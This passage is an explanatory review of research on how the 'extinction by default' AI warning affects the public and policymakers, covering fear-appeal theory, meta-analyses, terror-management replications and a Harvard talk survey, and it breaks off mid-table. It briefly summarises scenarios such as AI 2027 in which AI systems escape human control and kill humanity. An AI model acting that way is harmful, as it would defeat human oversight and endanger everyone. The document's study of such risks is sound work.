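# How warnings of near-certain extinction from AI affect the public and policymakers

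## The claim that AI will kill everyone unless it is stopped, and how persuasion is measured

The extinction-by-default narrative is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence built with anything like present methods will almost certainly end humanity, so its development must stop. A few organisations campaign on this claim, most prominently the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI worked mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and has since turned to what MIRI (2025) called "raising an alarm". PauseAI, a volunteer movement, and ControlAI, an advocacy group, make similar demands.

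How the claim affects people who hear it is a separate question from whether it is true, because people can ignore an accurate warning or act on a mistaken one. Communication researchers call this type of message a fear appeal, meaning that it tries to change what people think or do by describing a threat to them. Health campaigners have used fear appeals for decades, and researchers have long argued over when they work.

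### Extinction, by default, unless development stops

The main popular text is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. The book is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at thinking and planning. Its argument has three parts, and a reader can accept any one while rejecting the others.

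Yudkowsky and Soares warn of human extinction. They write that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add that they are not exaggerating. Mass unemployment would not fit this description, nor would AI systems ruling over surviving humans.

The outcome is also the default, and close to certain. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so, on this argument, they cannot make sure what a finished system will pursue. Nobody has to misuse the technology for the worst to happen. The near-certainty is conditional, however: it applies if someone builds superintelligence with something like today's techniques and understanding. Leaving aside other ways in which AI might kill everyone, the overall risk is a product:

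P(extinction) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(everyone dies, given that someone builds it)

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will almost certainly die. A reader could agree completely but see only a one-in-five chance that anyone builds it this century, and so report a 20 percent risk of extinction. A pollster who asked only for the overall risk would count that reader as a doubter.

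The final part of the claim is that only a halt can prevent extinction. The book's British publisher, Penguin, describes the authors as calling for "an immediate halt", and MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* outlines what that could involve. Governments would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and report smaller runs, down to 10<sup>22</sup>, to a new international agency. They would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into facilities that the agency monitors. Small training runs would stay legal, and the agency could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology. The drafters advise in a footnote against taking smaller steps first, because they think the situation is already out of hand.

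The proposed stop is indefinite, but it has a condition for ending. In a 2024 document on its communications strategy, MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that people should build them once they know how to do so safely. PauseAI wants a global halt to the most advanced AI development until it is safe and under democratic control. The word "pause" also covers much milder proposals, such as the six months requested in a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit. Campaigners do not keep the terms apart. MIRI writes of a "halt" in some places, but its page for volunteers has them ask their representatives for an "international pause". Someone who tells a pollster that they support a pause may have six months in mind.

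### Weaker warnings

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records their agreement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no estimate of how likely extinction is and no demand that anyone stop developing AI, so people who put the risk at one in a hundred could sign it, as could executives who went on building the technology. Its purpose, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to "open up discussion". MIRI has a more ambitious goal. In its 2024 strategy, it said it wanted to shatter the Overton window, the range of positions a politician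 can hold without seeming extreme, rather than shift it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is harder to classify. It is a story about how AI systems that automate AI research could escape human control within a few years. It has two endings. In one, the race between companies and countries continues and the AIs kill humanity; in the other, the leading American project slows down and people survive. The scenario therefore presents extinction as a vivid possibility that a slowdown could prevent, rather than as the certain result of building superintelligence with present methods.

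### From hearing the claim to changing policy

The campaigners' case for spreading the narrative has four steps: hearing the claim increases belief in the danger, belief produces support for a halt, support leads to attention and action, and action moves policymakers. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives nearly the same sequence, in which a treaty requires public awareness, then public support, then a feeling of responsibility among politicians. ControlAI asks its supporters to inform everyone they can and to write to lawmakers, most of whom it believes are unaware of the risk. PauseAI UK says its purpose is to turn "loose public concern into a focused political force".

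PauseAI and MIRI differ on what is holding back action on AI. PauseAI holds that most people already want AI development to slow down, and blames the lack of a pause on competition between companies and countries, a lack of urgency and the difficulty of taking in how bad things could get. MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff, because it thinks legislators will pass strong enough laws only if they "actually get it", and that otherwise the laws will be weakened by compromise. Public opinion also matters to MIRI because elected officials want to please voters, but a legislator convinced by the book could act before the public asks for anything.

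Some people drop out at each step between hearing a warning and acting on it. If a message convinced half its audience, half of those people came to favour an indefinite stop, and half of those did something about it, one listener in eight would have acted. That might be enough, since political movements seldom need majorities, but a large effect on belief can still lead to only a small effect on politics.

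Three reactions could also break the chain outright. Dismissal, or disbelieving or ignoring the warning, stops it at the start. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, expect the book's title to provoke this reaction because, they argue, reminders of death make people defensive, though they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Backlash means moving away from the position a message argues for, or turning against those who argue for it. It could happen when people choose a remedy. For example, a voter who might have backed licensing rules could hear a demand for a worldwide shutdown and turn against regulation altogether. It could also happen at the end of the chain, if officials stop meeting the campaigners. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will come whatever anyone does. Fatalistic people accept the warning but do nothing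 because they see no use in acting. Yudkowsky and Soares guard against this by following their statement that the default is lethal with the words "the situation is not hopeless".

Campaigners disagree about whether to warn bluntly or cautiously. MIRI accepts that bluntness may get it "discounted or uninvited in the short term", but gives three reasons for it: other groups already offer the diplomatic version, audiences can tell when someone is managing them, and a moderate message cannot motivate the drastic measures MIRI wants. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares adds that listeners treat the danger as shameful or serious depending on how the speaker acts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, advocates of incremental policy think a cautious tone preserves their access to government, industry and universities. The reviewer, Scott Alexander, remarks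 that each side thinks its own sincere view is also better public relations. Neither side has much data. In December 2025, three months after the book came out, MIRI was still looking for someone to measure which of its arguments worked.

### What each type of study can show

An opinion poll asks a sample of people, ideally one that resembles the whole population, the same questions at one moment. Pollsters can learn how many people agree with a statement, but not why they agree or whether they had thought about it before being asked. To measure an issue's salience, meaning how high it ranks among the things people think about or vote on, pollsters have to ask people to compare it with other issues. Results also depend heavily on who answers. Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 70 percent of American voters in one poll agreed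 with the 2023 statement, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a survey.

Researchers measure the effect of a message with a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers afterwards. Suppose a researcher gives a random half of 1,000 people a page from the book and the other half a page about gardening, then asks everyone whether they favour an indefinite stop to superintelligence research. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be alike in other respects, and the difference between their answers estimates the effect of the page. If 45 percent of those who read the page from the book favour the stop and 40 percent of the others do, the estimated effect is five percentage points. The margin of error is about six points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Detecting a five-point effect reliably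 takes roughly 1,500 people in each group.

Experiments also have limitations. Researchers usually pay participants to read a short text, so they can measure disbelief but not how many people would have scrolled past. The opinions participants report minutes later may not last a month. An average can also hide backlash. If a tenth of readers become more supportive of halting AI and another tenth become less supportive by the same amount, the measured effect is zero.

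A pre-post study asks the same people the same questions before and after a message, often with no comparison group. Unlike a poll, it shows who changed their answers and in which direction. Without a comparison group, though, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of answering twice, or of being in a room where the expected answer is obvious. Kestin and Soares used this design at a Harvard talk about the book, and they list self-selection and social pressure among its limits.

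A message test asks people to rate messages or choose among them. Trippenbach and colleagues used a version called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random from a set of 18, and respondents picked the ones that would most and least motivate them to take an action such as signing a petition. Forcing a choice prevents people from rating every message highly. The scores are relative, with zero meaning that a message was picked as strongest as often as weakest, so even the lowest-scoring message may persuade many people. A message may also score highly because it repeats what people already believed. Respondents are also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly.

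In a focus group, a moderator leads a small number of people through a conversation, so researchers hear the reasoning behind people's answers and the words they choose. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' groups, for instance, cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely thought of it as a political matter, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility, which a table of scores would not have revealed. However, researchers cannot tell from a few groups how common such a view is, and one confident talker can sway the rest of the group.

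None of these methods directly measures political action, so researchers also need records of what people did, such as letters sent, money given and marches attended. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google searches as a rough measure of salience and called it limited. MIRI's *March to Stop Superintelligence* page invites people to promise to march in Washington if 100,000 others do, and an undated tally there puts the number of pledges at 1,056. This small number reflects how many people had come across the page and could travel to Washington, as well as how many the argument had convinced. Policymakers seldom answer surveys, so the evidence about them consists mostly of votes, public statements and what they tell lobbyists in private.

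### Most studies tested a weaker claim

Few studies have tested how people respond to the full claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone unless it is stopped indefinitely. Most have asked about, or presented, the weaker claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, which many people can accept without changing their minds about anything else. Results for the weaker claim may not carry over to the stronger one, which might alarm people more or strike them as absurd. Findings are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the words people read or heard. Even a single study can mix the two claims. The Harvard audience heard Soares argue the full case, but one of the questions measuring its reaction used the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.

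## How fear appeals work: threat, efficacy and avoidance

Researchers have run experiments on fear appeals since the early 1950s, mostly to find out whether frightening people makes them take better care of their health. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to alarming messages, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. Two were forms of dismissal, in which people stopped paying attention or avoided the message by forgetting it or playing down the danger. The third was a form of backlash, in which people became aggressive towards the person warning them.

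Psychologists at that time treated fear as a drive, like hunger, which people act to relieve. They expected a moderate dose to work best, because too little would leave people unmoved and too much would make them turn away. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, report that researchers gave up this inverted-U theory in the 1970s for lack of evidence. In 1970 Howard Leventhal argued instead that a frightened person has both a danger and a fear to manage, and can manage one without the other. A smoker afraid of cancer can quit smoking, or can stop reading about cancer. Leventhal did not explain what determines which response a person chooses, but later theorists tried to.

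### Weighing the threat, then the remedy

Protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers published in 1975 and revised in 1983, divides the audience's reaction into four judgements. People judge how severe a danger is and how likely it is to reach them, which together make up perceived threat. They also judge whether the recommended remedy would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). A smoker might accept that lung cancer kills, that smokers often get it and that quitting would lower her risk, but still be sure that she could never quit.

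Rogers expected people to protect themselves when they rate both the threat and the remedy highly. According to Allen and Witte, experiments usually show at least one threat judgement working in combination with at least one efficacy judgement, although Rogers never confirmed that all four judgements work together. They also note that the theory explains why people accept a message but not when or how a fear appeal fails.

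Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, combines Rogers's judgements with Leventhal's two ways of coping and puts them in order. People first weigh the threat. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and likely to affect them, fear pushes them to weigh the remedy. People who think the remedy would work, and that they can carry it out, attend to the danger and usually do what the message recommends, which Witte calls danger control. People who doubt the remedy or their ability to carry it out conclude that they cannot control the danger, so they control their fear instead. They may deny the threat, avoid thinking about it, or reject the message as manipulative.

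| | High efficacy: "this would work, and I can do it" | Low efficacy: "this wouldn't work, or I can't do it" |
|---|---|---|
| **High threat:** "this is terrible and will probably reach me" | Danger control: people adopt the remedy | Fear control: denial, avoidance, resentment of the messenger |
| **Low threat:** "this is minor or unlikely" | People see no reason to act | People ignore the message |

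Efficacy in this table means what listeners believe, which may differ from what a message tells them. Allen and Witte write that people rely on their past experience and earlier beliefs when a message doesn't mention a remedy.

They also describe how the judgements combine. Severity and likelihood add together, as do the two kinds of efficacy, and the totals multiply:

motivation to act on the danger = (severity + likelihood) × (response efficacy + self-efficacy)

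Suppose people rate each item from 0 to 10. A listener might give a flu vaccine 6 for severity, 4 for likelihood, and 9 for each kind of efficacy, which makes 10 × 18 = 180. The same listener might give AI extinction 10 for severity and 8 for likelihood, but only 4 for whether a worldwide halt would work and 1 for their own ability to do anything about it. The threat is nearly twice as high, but the motivation is half as much, at 18 × 5 = 90. These numbers are invented, and the formula is cruder than Witte's verbal account. It would still predict some motivation for an effective remedy that nobody could carry out, whereas in Witte's account doubt about either kind of efficacy is enough to lead people to fear control.

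### Near-certain extinction in the model

In the extinction-by-default narrative, the threat is as severe as possible and almost certain if someone builds superintelligence. But people who are told that extinction is almost certain may not feel that it is. Allen and Witte found that messages stressing a danger's severity had a fairly strong effect on how severe people thought it was (a correlation of 0.44), while messages stressing people's vulnerability had a weaker effect on how vulnerable they felt (0.30). Few people need persuading that human extinction would be severe, so on Witte's model the first question is whether they think it could happen to them. Those who find the idea far-fetched will dismiss the message without considering the remedy.

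Listeners who take the danger seriously must then be convinced that they can act and that acting will help, which is harder. In a health campaign, the recommended action is usually itself the remedy. A person who wears a condom lowers his own risk of HIV, whatever anyone else does. The campaign to stop AI asks listeners to write to a legislator or promise to march, but the remedy is an indefinite worldwide halt that governments would have to agree on and enforce against one another. Writing a letter is easy, so self-efficacy in the narrow sense may be high, but listeners will doubt response efficacy because one letter hardly changes the chance of a treaty.

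The narrative's logic makes this problem worse. If anyone can end the world by building superintelligence, neither a national law nor a halt that leaves out one determined country would work. The MIRI drafters' advice against smaller first steps follows from this view of the danger, but it also removes partial remedies, such as licensing or testing, that a sceptical listener might find achievable. A campaigner who put the risk at one in ten could present such measures as worthwhile.

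Campaigners do offer people some sense of efficacy. MIRI's march pledge takes effect only if enough others sign, which addresses the objection that one marcher achieves nothing. The relevant belief is collective efficacy, the confidence that a group can bring about the remedy. Someone who feels powerless alone may still believe that a large enough movement could win a treaty, as people did with earlier arms agreements. The two-by-two table does not treat this belief separately. Whether the narrative leads to action or to fear control may therefore depend less on how frightening it is than on whether listeners think governments would agree to a halt and keep to it.

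### What four reviews found

Witte's model has been influential, but researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports it. Much of the argument is between researchers who have published meta-analyses, which are statistical reviews that average the results of many experiments. Most meta-analyses report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the fear appeal ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

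*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) covered more than 100 articles. Witte and Allen's 2004 French paper is a translation of this review without the statistical sections. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter inclusion criteria. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) assembled the largest collection of studies, and *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reviewed much of the same material again to separate self-efficacy from response efficacy.

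| Review | Evidence | Average effect of fear appeals | Conclusion about efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | More than 100 articles | Correlations of 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions, 0.15 with behaviour (*d* of roughly 0.2 to 0.3) | Strong fear with high efficacy changes behaviour most; strong fear with low efficacy produces the most defensiveness |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments, behaviour only | *d* = 0.11, which could be zero | Threat changes behaviour only when efficacy is high |
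| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 127 articles, 248 samples, 27,372 people | *d* = 0.29 | *d* = 0.43 with a statement about efficacy, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 84 papers, 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | *d* = 0.31 | Only assurance that the remedy works adds to the effect |

All four averages are positive. In the three larger reviews, frightening messages tend to move people a little way towards what the message recommends, and more frightening messages do better than mild ones. But when Tannenbaum and colleagues compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples, they found almost no difference (*d* = −0.05, 95 percent confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). They suggest that fear has a maximum effective dose, after which more fear does neither good nor harm, although the interval is wide enough to hide a real effect in either direction. If they are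 right, a campaigner gains little by moving from "AI could cause a catastrophe" to "AI will kill everyone", and still has to defend the harder remedy.

Bigsby and Albarracín note that most of this research compares different people who saw different messages. Studies that track the same person through rising levels of fear have found that its effect follows a curve instead of a straight line, which partly revives the old inverted-U idea.

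They also found that response efficacy (whether the remedy works) mattered more than self-efficacy (whether people can carry it out). Fear appeals that assured people the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those with no information about whether it works. Telling people that they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). They advise campaigners to always include evidence that the remedy works. The result fits poorly with Witte's model, in which people need both beliefs, but the evidence is limited, because only one of the 84 papers had varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy.

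That paper, a 1987 study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, illustrates how noisy individual experiments can be. Tannenbaum and colleagues list its four versions separately, with 40 people in each. Stressing how likely the danger was had its largest effect on intentions (*d* = 1.42) when the message contained nothing about efficacy, and no positive effect (*d* = −0.11) when the message told readers that they were capable of exercising. Averages over many studies are more trustworthy than any single study, but they hide a great deal of variation.

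### Does threat without a remedy backfire?

Researchers on both sides accept that a warning works better with a believable remedy. They disagree about what happens without one. The dispute is easiest to see in a small equation:

effect of threat = α + β × E

E is 1 if the message offers a convincing remedy and 0 if it does not. α is the effect of the threat alone, and β is the extra effect of the remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues' averages give α = 0.21 and β = 0.22, so a threat without a remedy still persuades, but about half as well. They call this the weak version of the efficacy hypothesis. In the strong version, α is negative, so a threat without a remedy drives people away from the recommended action. Peters and colleagues found α indistinguishable from zero and β positive. Witte and Allen found that threat and efficacy each helped, but that the interaction between them was not significant.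 That would make β about zero, though they warned against drawing conclusions from this result.

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Kok, Peters and colleagues replied in 2018 with a paper that called the belief in fear appeals false. That paper drew at least seven published responses, which are listed in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

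Differences in method explain much of the gap between the reviewers. Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Such experiments are suited to showing an interaction, but only six qualified. Tannenbaum and colleagues included any experiment that varied the amount of fear, and checked afterwards whether each message mentioned efficacy. Their comparison of 0.43 with 0.21 is therefore mostly between different studies, with different topics and audiences, and something other than efficacy could explain part of the difference. When Bigsby and Albarracín looked only at the 19 comparisons that varied efficacy within the same experiment, adding it to a frightening message had a much larger effect (*d* = 0.79).

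A warning that leaves out the remedy also differs from one that disparages it. Bigsby and Albarracín point out that earlier researchers had usually treated the two as the same. Their own review coded them separately and found that frightening messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a small positive effect (0.23, from 17 comparisons), while those that stressed how difficult the remedy was had an effect close to zero (0.09, from 10). Neither kind backfired on average. Bigsby and Albarracín advise caution because few researchers have tested discouraging messages, which many consider unethical, and because experimenters may write the frightening message better than the comparison text. Their review is also not independent of the 2015 one, since Albarracín worked on both and the new search contributed only 15 of the 158 comparisons.

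The measured effect of a fear appeal also depends on the outcome chosen. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the first two are easier to shift. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccine uptake between a flipchart with a fear appeal and one without.

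None of the three measures would detect someone who denies the danger to feel better and otherwise carries on as before. Witte and Allen did look for this reaction, and found that stronger fear appeals were correlated with more defensive responses (0.20) as well as more acceptance of the message (0.11 to 0.15). People who responded defensively tended to accept the message less. Both camps can therefore be partly right, since fear appeals can increase acceptance on average even if a minority of people respond defensively.

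When fear appeals fail, they typically have little or no effect, as in a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella from Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection. A threatening message with weak efficacy left people's intentions almost unchanged (*d* = −0.01, 277 people), while one with strong efficacy shifted them substantially (*d* = 0.81, 278 people). The evidence as a whole suggests that the extinction-by-default narrative will usually fail to persuade listeners who doubt the remedy. It could also push them in the opposite direction, but this is unproven.

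### Reminders of death

Terror management theory gives a different reason to expect defensiveness, even from listeners who believe in the remedy. Its founders, Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, argued that people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to their self-esteem and the values of their culture. The theory predicts that a reminder of death first prompts people to push the thought away, for example by refuting the information, and later, when they are no longer thinking about death, to defend their self-esteem and their view of the world more strongly. In the best-known demonstration, from 1994, Americans asked to imagine their own deaths expressed more pro-American views than those asked to imagine watching television.

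This is why Trippenbach and colleagues expected the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to put people off. Under the theory, readers might find reasons to disbelieve the book, or cling to what they already value, such as technological progress or their own country's lead in the industry.

The main experimental effect has held up poorly in recent tests. In the largest, Many Labs 4, Klein and colleagues repeated the 1994 experiment at 21 laboratories with 2,281 participants before exclusions. Some laboratories followed a procedure approved by experts on the theory, and others designed their own. Klein and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.07 on a scale similar to *d* (95 percent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17) and concluded that there was little evidence that thinking about death made people defend their worldview more strongly. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen,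 Berkhout and colleagues, describes the result and the argument that followed.

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied in 2020, after the first version of the results came out. They argued that Klein and colleagues had departed from their own published plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people per condition at each laboratory. When they excluded the laboratories that fell short, they found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Pyszczynski had an interest in the outcome because he helped found the theory and co-wrote the 1994 study, but the complaint concerned a real ambiguity. Hoogeveen and colleagues responded by analysing the data under every defensible combination of exclusion rules, which produced 45 distinct sets of participants. The data counted against the effect in most of these sets, so the significant result depended heavily on one way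 of choosing whom to include.

Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, ran two more experiments, one of them with 784 Americans online, and found no effect on patriotism or any of their other measures. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critical blog post, cites a review by Chen and colleagues of more than 800 studies, but that number is weak evidence for the theory if journals tended to publish the successful ones. A *Registered Replication Report* by 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with 3,447 participants, did confirm one part of the theory, that reminders of death make people think about death, especially when researchers measure those thoughts straight away. It leaves open whether the thoughts make people defensive.

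These experiments also differ from the warnings that concern campaigners, because participants thought about their own deaths and then answered questions about something else, such as their country. Tannenbaum and colleagues provide a closer test, because 89 of their 248 samples had seen a fear appeal that mentioned death. They tested three predictions that other researchers had drawn from terror management theory and found support for none. For example, messages that mentioned death did not become reliably more effective once people had time to recover from the initial shock.

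In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, when the outcome was measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.27), compared with 0.34 (0.25 to 0.44) for messages that did not. They used a strict rule, counting a difference as real only if the two confidence intervals did not overlap, and these overlap slightly. A direct comparison puts the gap at more than twice its standard error, which would normally count as significant. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, such as topic. The figures are compatible with talk of death making a warning less persuasive at first, but both effects are positive, so they do not suggest that it moves people in the opposite direction.

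### From personal health to a political demand

About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concerned health topics such as smoking, condoms and cancer screening. Many participants were students, and the average age in Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples was under 23. Most outcomes came from questions that people answered soon after reading. A demand for an indefinite halt to AI development differs from these messages in several ways that matter in the theories.

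The effect of a fear appeal depends partly on what the listener already believes about the remedy. Most smokers know that quitting would be good for them, so a warning about smoking can leave this out. Few people have any experience of international treaties on computing, and many may assume that such treaties fail. The average effect of 0.21 for fear appeals without an efficacy statement may therefore overstate the effect of a warning about AI that does not explain how a halt would work.

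Getting vaccinated and campaigning for a treaty also differ in who benefits. Vaccination mostly protects the person who gets it, while a treaty's benefits would be shared by eight billion people, whether or not they campaigned for it. Even a listener who is confident that the movement will succeed therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. Rogers's four judgements don't cover this, and none of the four reviews reports a result for collective efficacy.

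Health warnings often come from doctors or government agencies, while warnings about AI extinction come from little-known campaign groups. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected trust in the source to matter, but most of the studies they reviewed gave too little detail to test this.

Some findings are more encouraging for campaigners. Fear appeals worked about twice as well for actions that people need to take only once (0.43) as for those they have to repeat (0.21), and signing a petition or writing to a legislator is closer to a one-time action. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals had a similar average effect on health (0.28) and other topics (0.31).

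The evidence on public issues is thin and inconsistent. For messages about the environment or society, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 across 13 samples, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 across 11 comparisons on similar topics, the smallest for any topic in their review. Because they excluded studies that measured only attitudes and adjusted for the efficacy information in each message, their figure may be a better guide to what people do or intend to do about a public problem. They list politics among the areas where fear appeals need more testing. Experiments on climate messages, and one that used fearful or hopeful articles about AI, are closer to the case of AI than most of the studies in the four reviews.

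The choice between these figures makes a large practical difference. Suppose that 40 percent of people would favour a halt without hearing any warning, and that support varies along a scale, with people saying yes above a certain point. An effect of 0.29, the overall average in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, would raise support to about 51 percent, while an effect of 0.06 would raise it to about 42 percent.

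## Belief: whether the arguments raise people's estimate of the risk

In Witte's model, people who find a danger far-fetched never consider the remedy, so a warning about AI has to change beliefs before it can win support for halting AI development. Researchers measure three aspects of belief separately. Awareness means having heard that AI might wipe out humanity, and perhaps thinking of it without prompting. Probability is how likely a person thinks that outcome is, and confidence is how sure they are of that estimate.

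A person's estimate of the risk and their confidence in that estimate can change independently. A computer scientist who knows the argument well may put the risk at 1 percent and feel certain about it. Someone who has never considered the question may tell a pollster 30 percent because the poll requires a number, then give a different number a week later. If an article raises that person's answer to 40 percent but leaves them just as unsure, the change may not last.

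### A talk about the book at Harvard

Kestin and Soares ran the study closest to the extinction-by-default narrative at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares summarised the book's case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, of whom 129 filled in an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 the same survey afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match answers from both surveys for 89 people.

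Attendees were asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The question is close to the book's conditional claim, but attendees still had to judge whether anyone would manage to build superintelligence. It is also weaker than the book's claim, because someone who expected people to survive under the control of machines could have given a very high answer.

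Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint to calculate an average:

| Range chosen | Under 5% | 5–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–95% | Above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as | 2.5% | 12.5% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 87.5% | 97.5% |

The mean of the 89 midpoints rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent after it. This measure is crude, because an attendee who went from 58 to 62 percent counts as having moved 20 points, while one who went from 41 to 59 percent counts as not having moved. Kestin and Soares report the median in their abstract, where it rises from 50 to 70 percent. But the median of grouped answers can only jump from one midpoint to another, so the mean gives a better idea of how much opinion changed.

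Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. To see whether this could be chance, Kestin and Soares compared two hypotheses. In one, people who change their answer are equally likely to go up or down. In the other, they go up as often as they did that evening, 29 times in 35. The observed split is thousands of times more probable under the second hypothesis:

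[(29/35)<sup>29</sup> × (6/35)<sup>6</sup>] ÷ (1/2)<sup>35</sup> ≈ 3,734

Random variation is therefore a poor explanation for the rise. But the ratio does not show what caused it, and would be just as large if people had raised their answers to please the speaker.

After an hour with one of the book's authors, 35 percent of the audience still put the risk below 40 percent, and the average estimate was far from near-certainty. Some of the doubters may have thought that nobody would build superintelligence.

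How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing about it and raised their estimate. All the groups started from similar estimates, so the differences between them arose during the event.

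None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to follow the objections raised in the conversation, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard Soares's arguments and taken them into account, which would explain why eight did not change their estimates. Two people changing their minds is very weak evidence that experts find the case unconvincing. The ten were also an unusual group of experts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, on which Kestin and Soares modeled their question, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Those researchers answered without the assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded, but this may not account for the whole gap between the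 two groups.

The pattern among newcomers is stronger, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might have decided that they had known only a little beforehand, which would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they were.

Attendees' average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident went from 17 to 28 percent. The increase was again largest (0.80 points) among those who had known little. People who raised their estimate of the risk also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really changed their beliefs. That is a reasonable reading, but newcomers who spend an hour listening to a well-prepared advocate can become more confident than they should be.

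These people had chosen to attend an event with "everyone dies" in its title, and they gave extinction or disempowerment even odds before it started. About half of them are missing from the matched results, including 40 who answered only the first survey. If some of the 40 left early because they were unimpressed, the average rise is too high. The survey had no comparison group, and Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. The survey was anonymous and the arithmetic is easy to check, but a researcher with no stake in the result might have asked different questions.

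The audience was not asked whether anyone should halt AI development. The closest question to policy was whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Agreement rose from 93 percent before the event to 96 percent after it, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. But people can agree with the statement without wanting AI companies to stop.

### News items and short arguments

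Most people who encounter the narrative will do so through an article or a video, not an hour in person with Soares. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, tested seven news items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading or watching their item. One of the items was Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown and was an early popular statement of the narrative.

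| News item | Change in average probability of extinction from AI | Change in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Yudkowsky: "Shut It Down" | +11 points | +1.3 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | +9 | +1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing experiments | +9 | +1.5 |
| *The Economist*, "How to stop AI going rogue" | about +8 | +1.5 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | about +8 | +0.7 |
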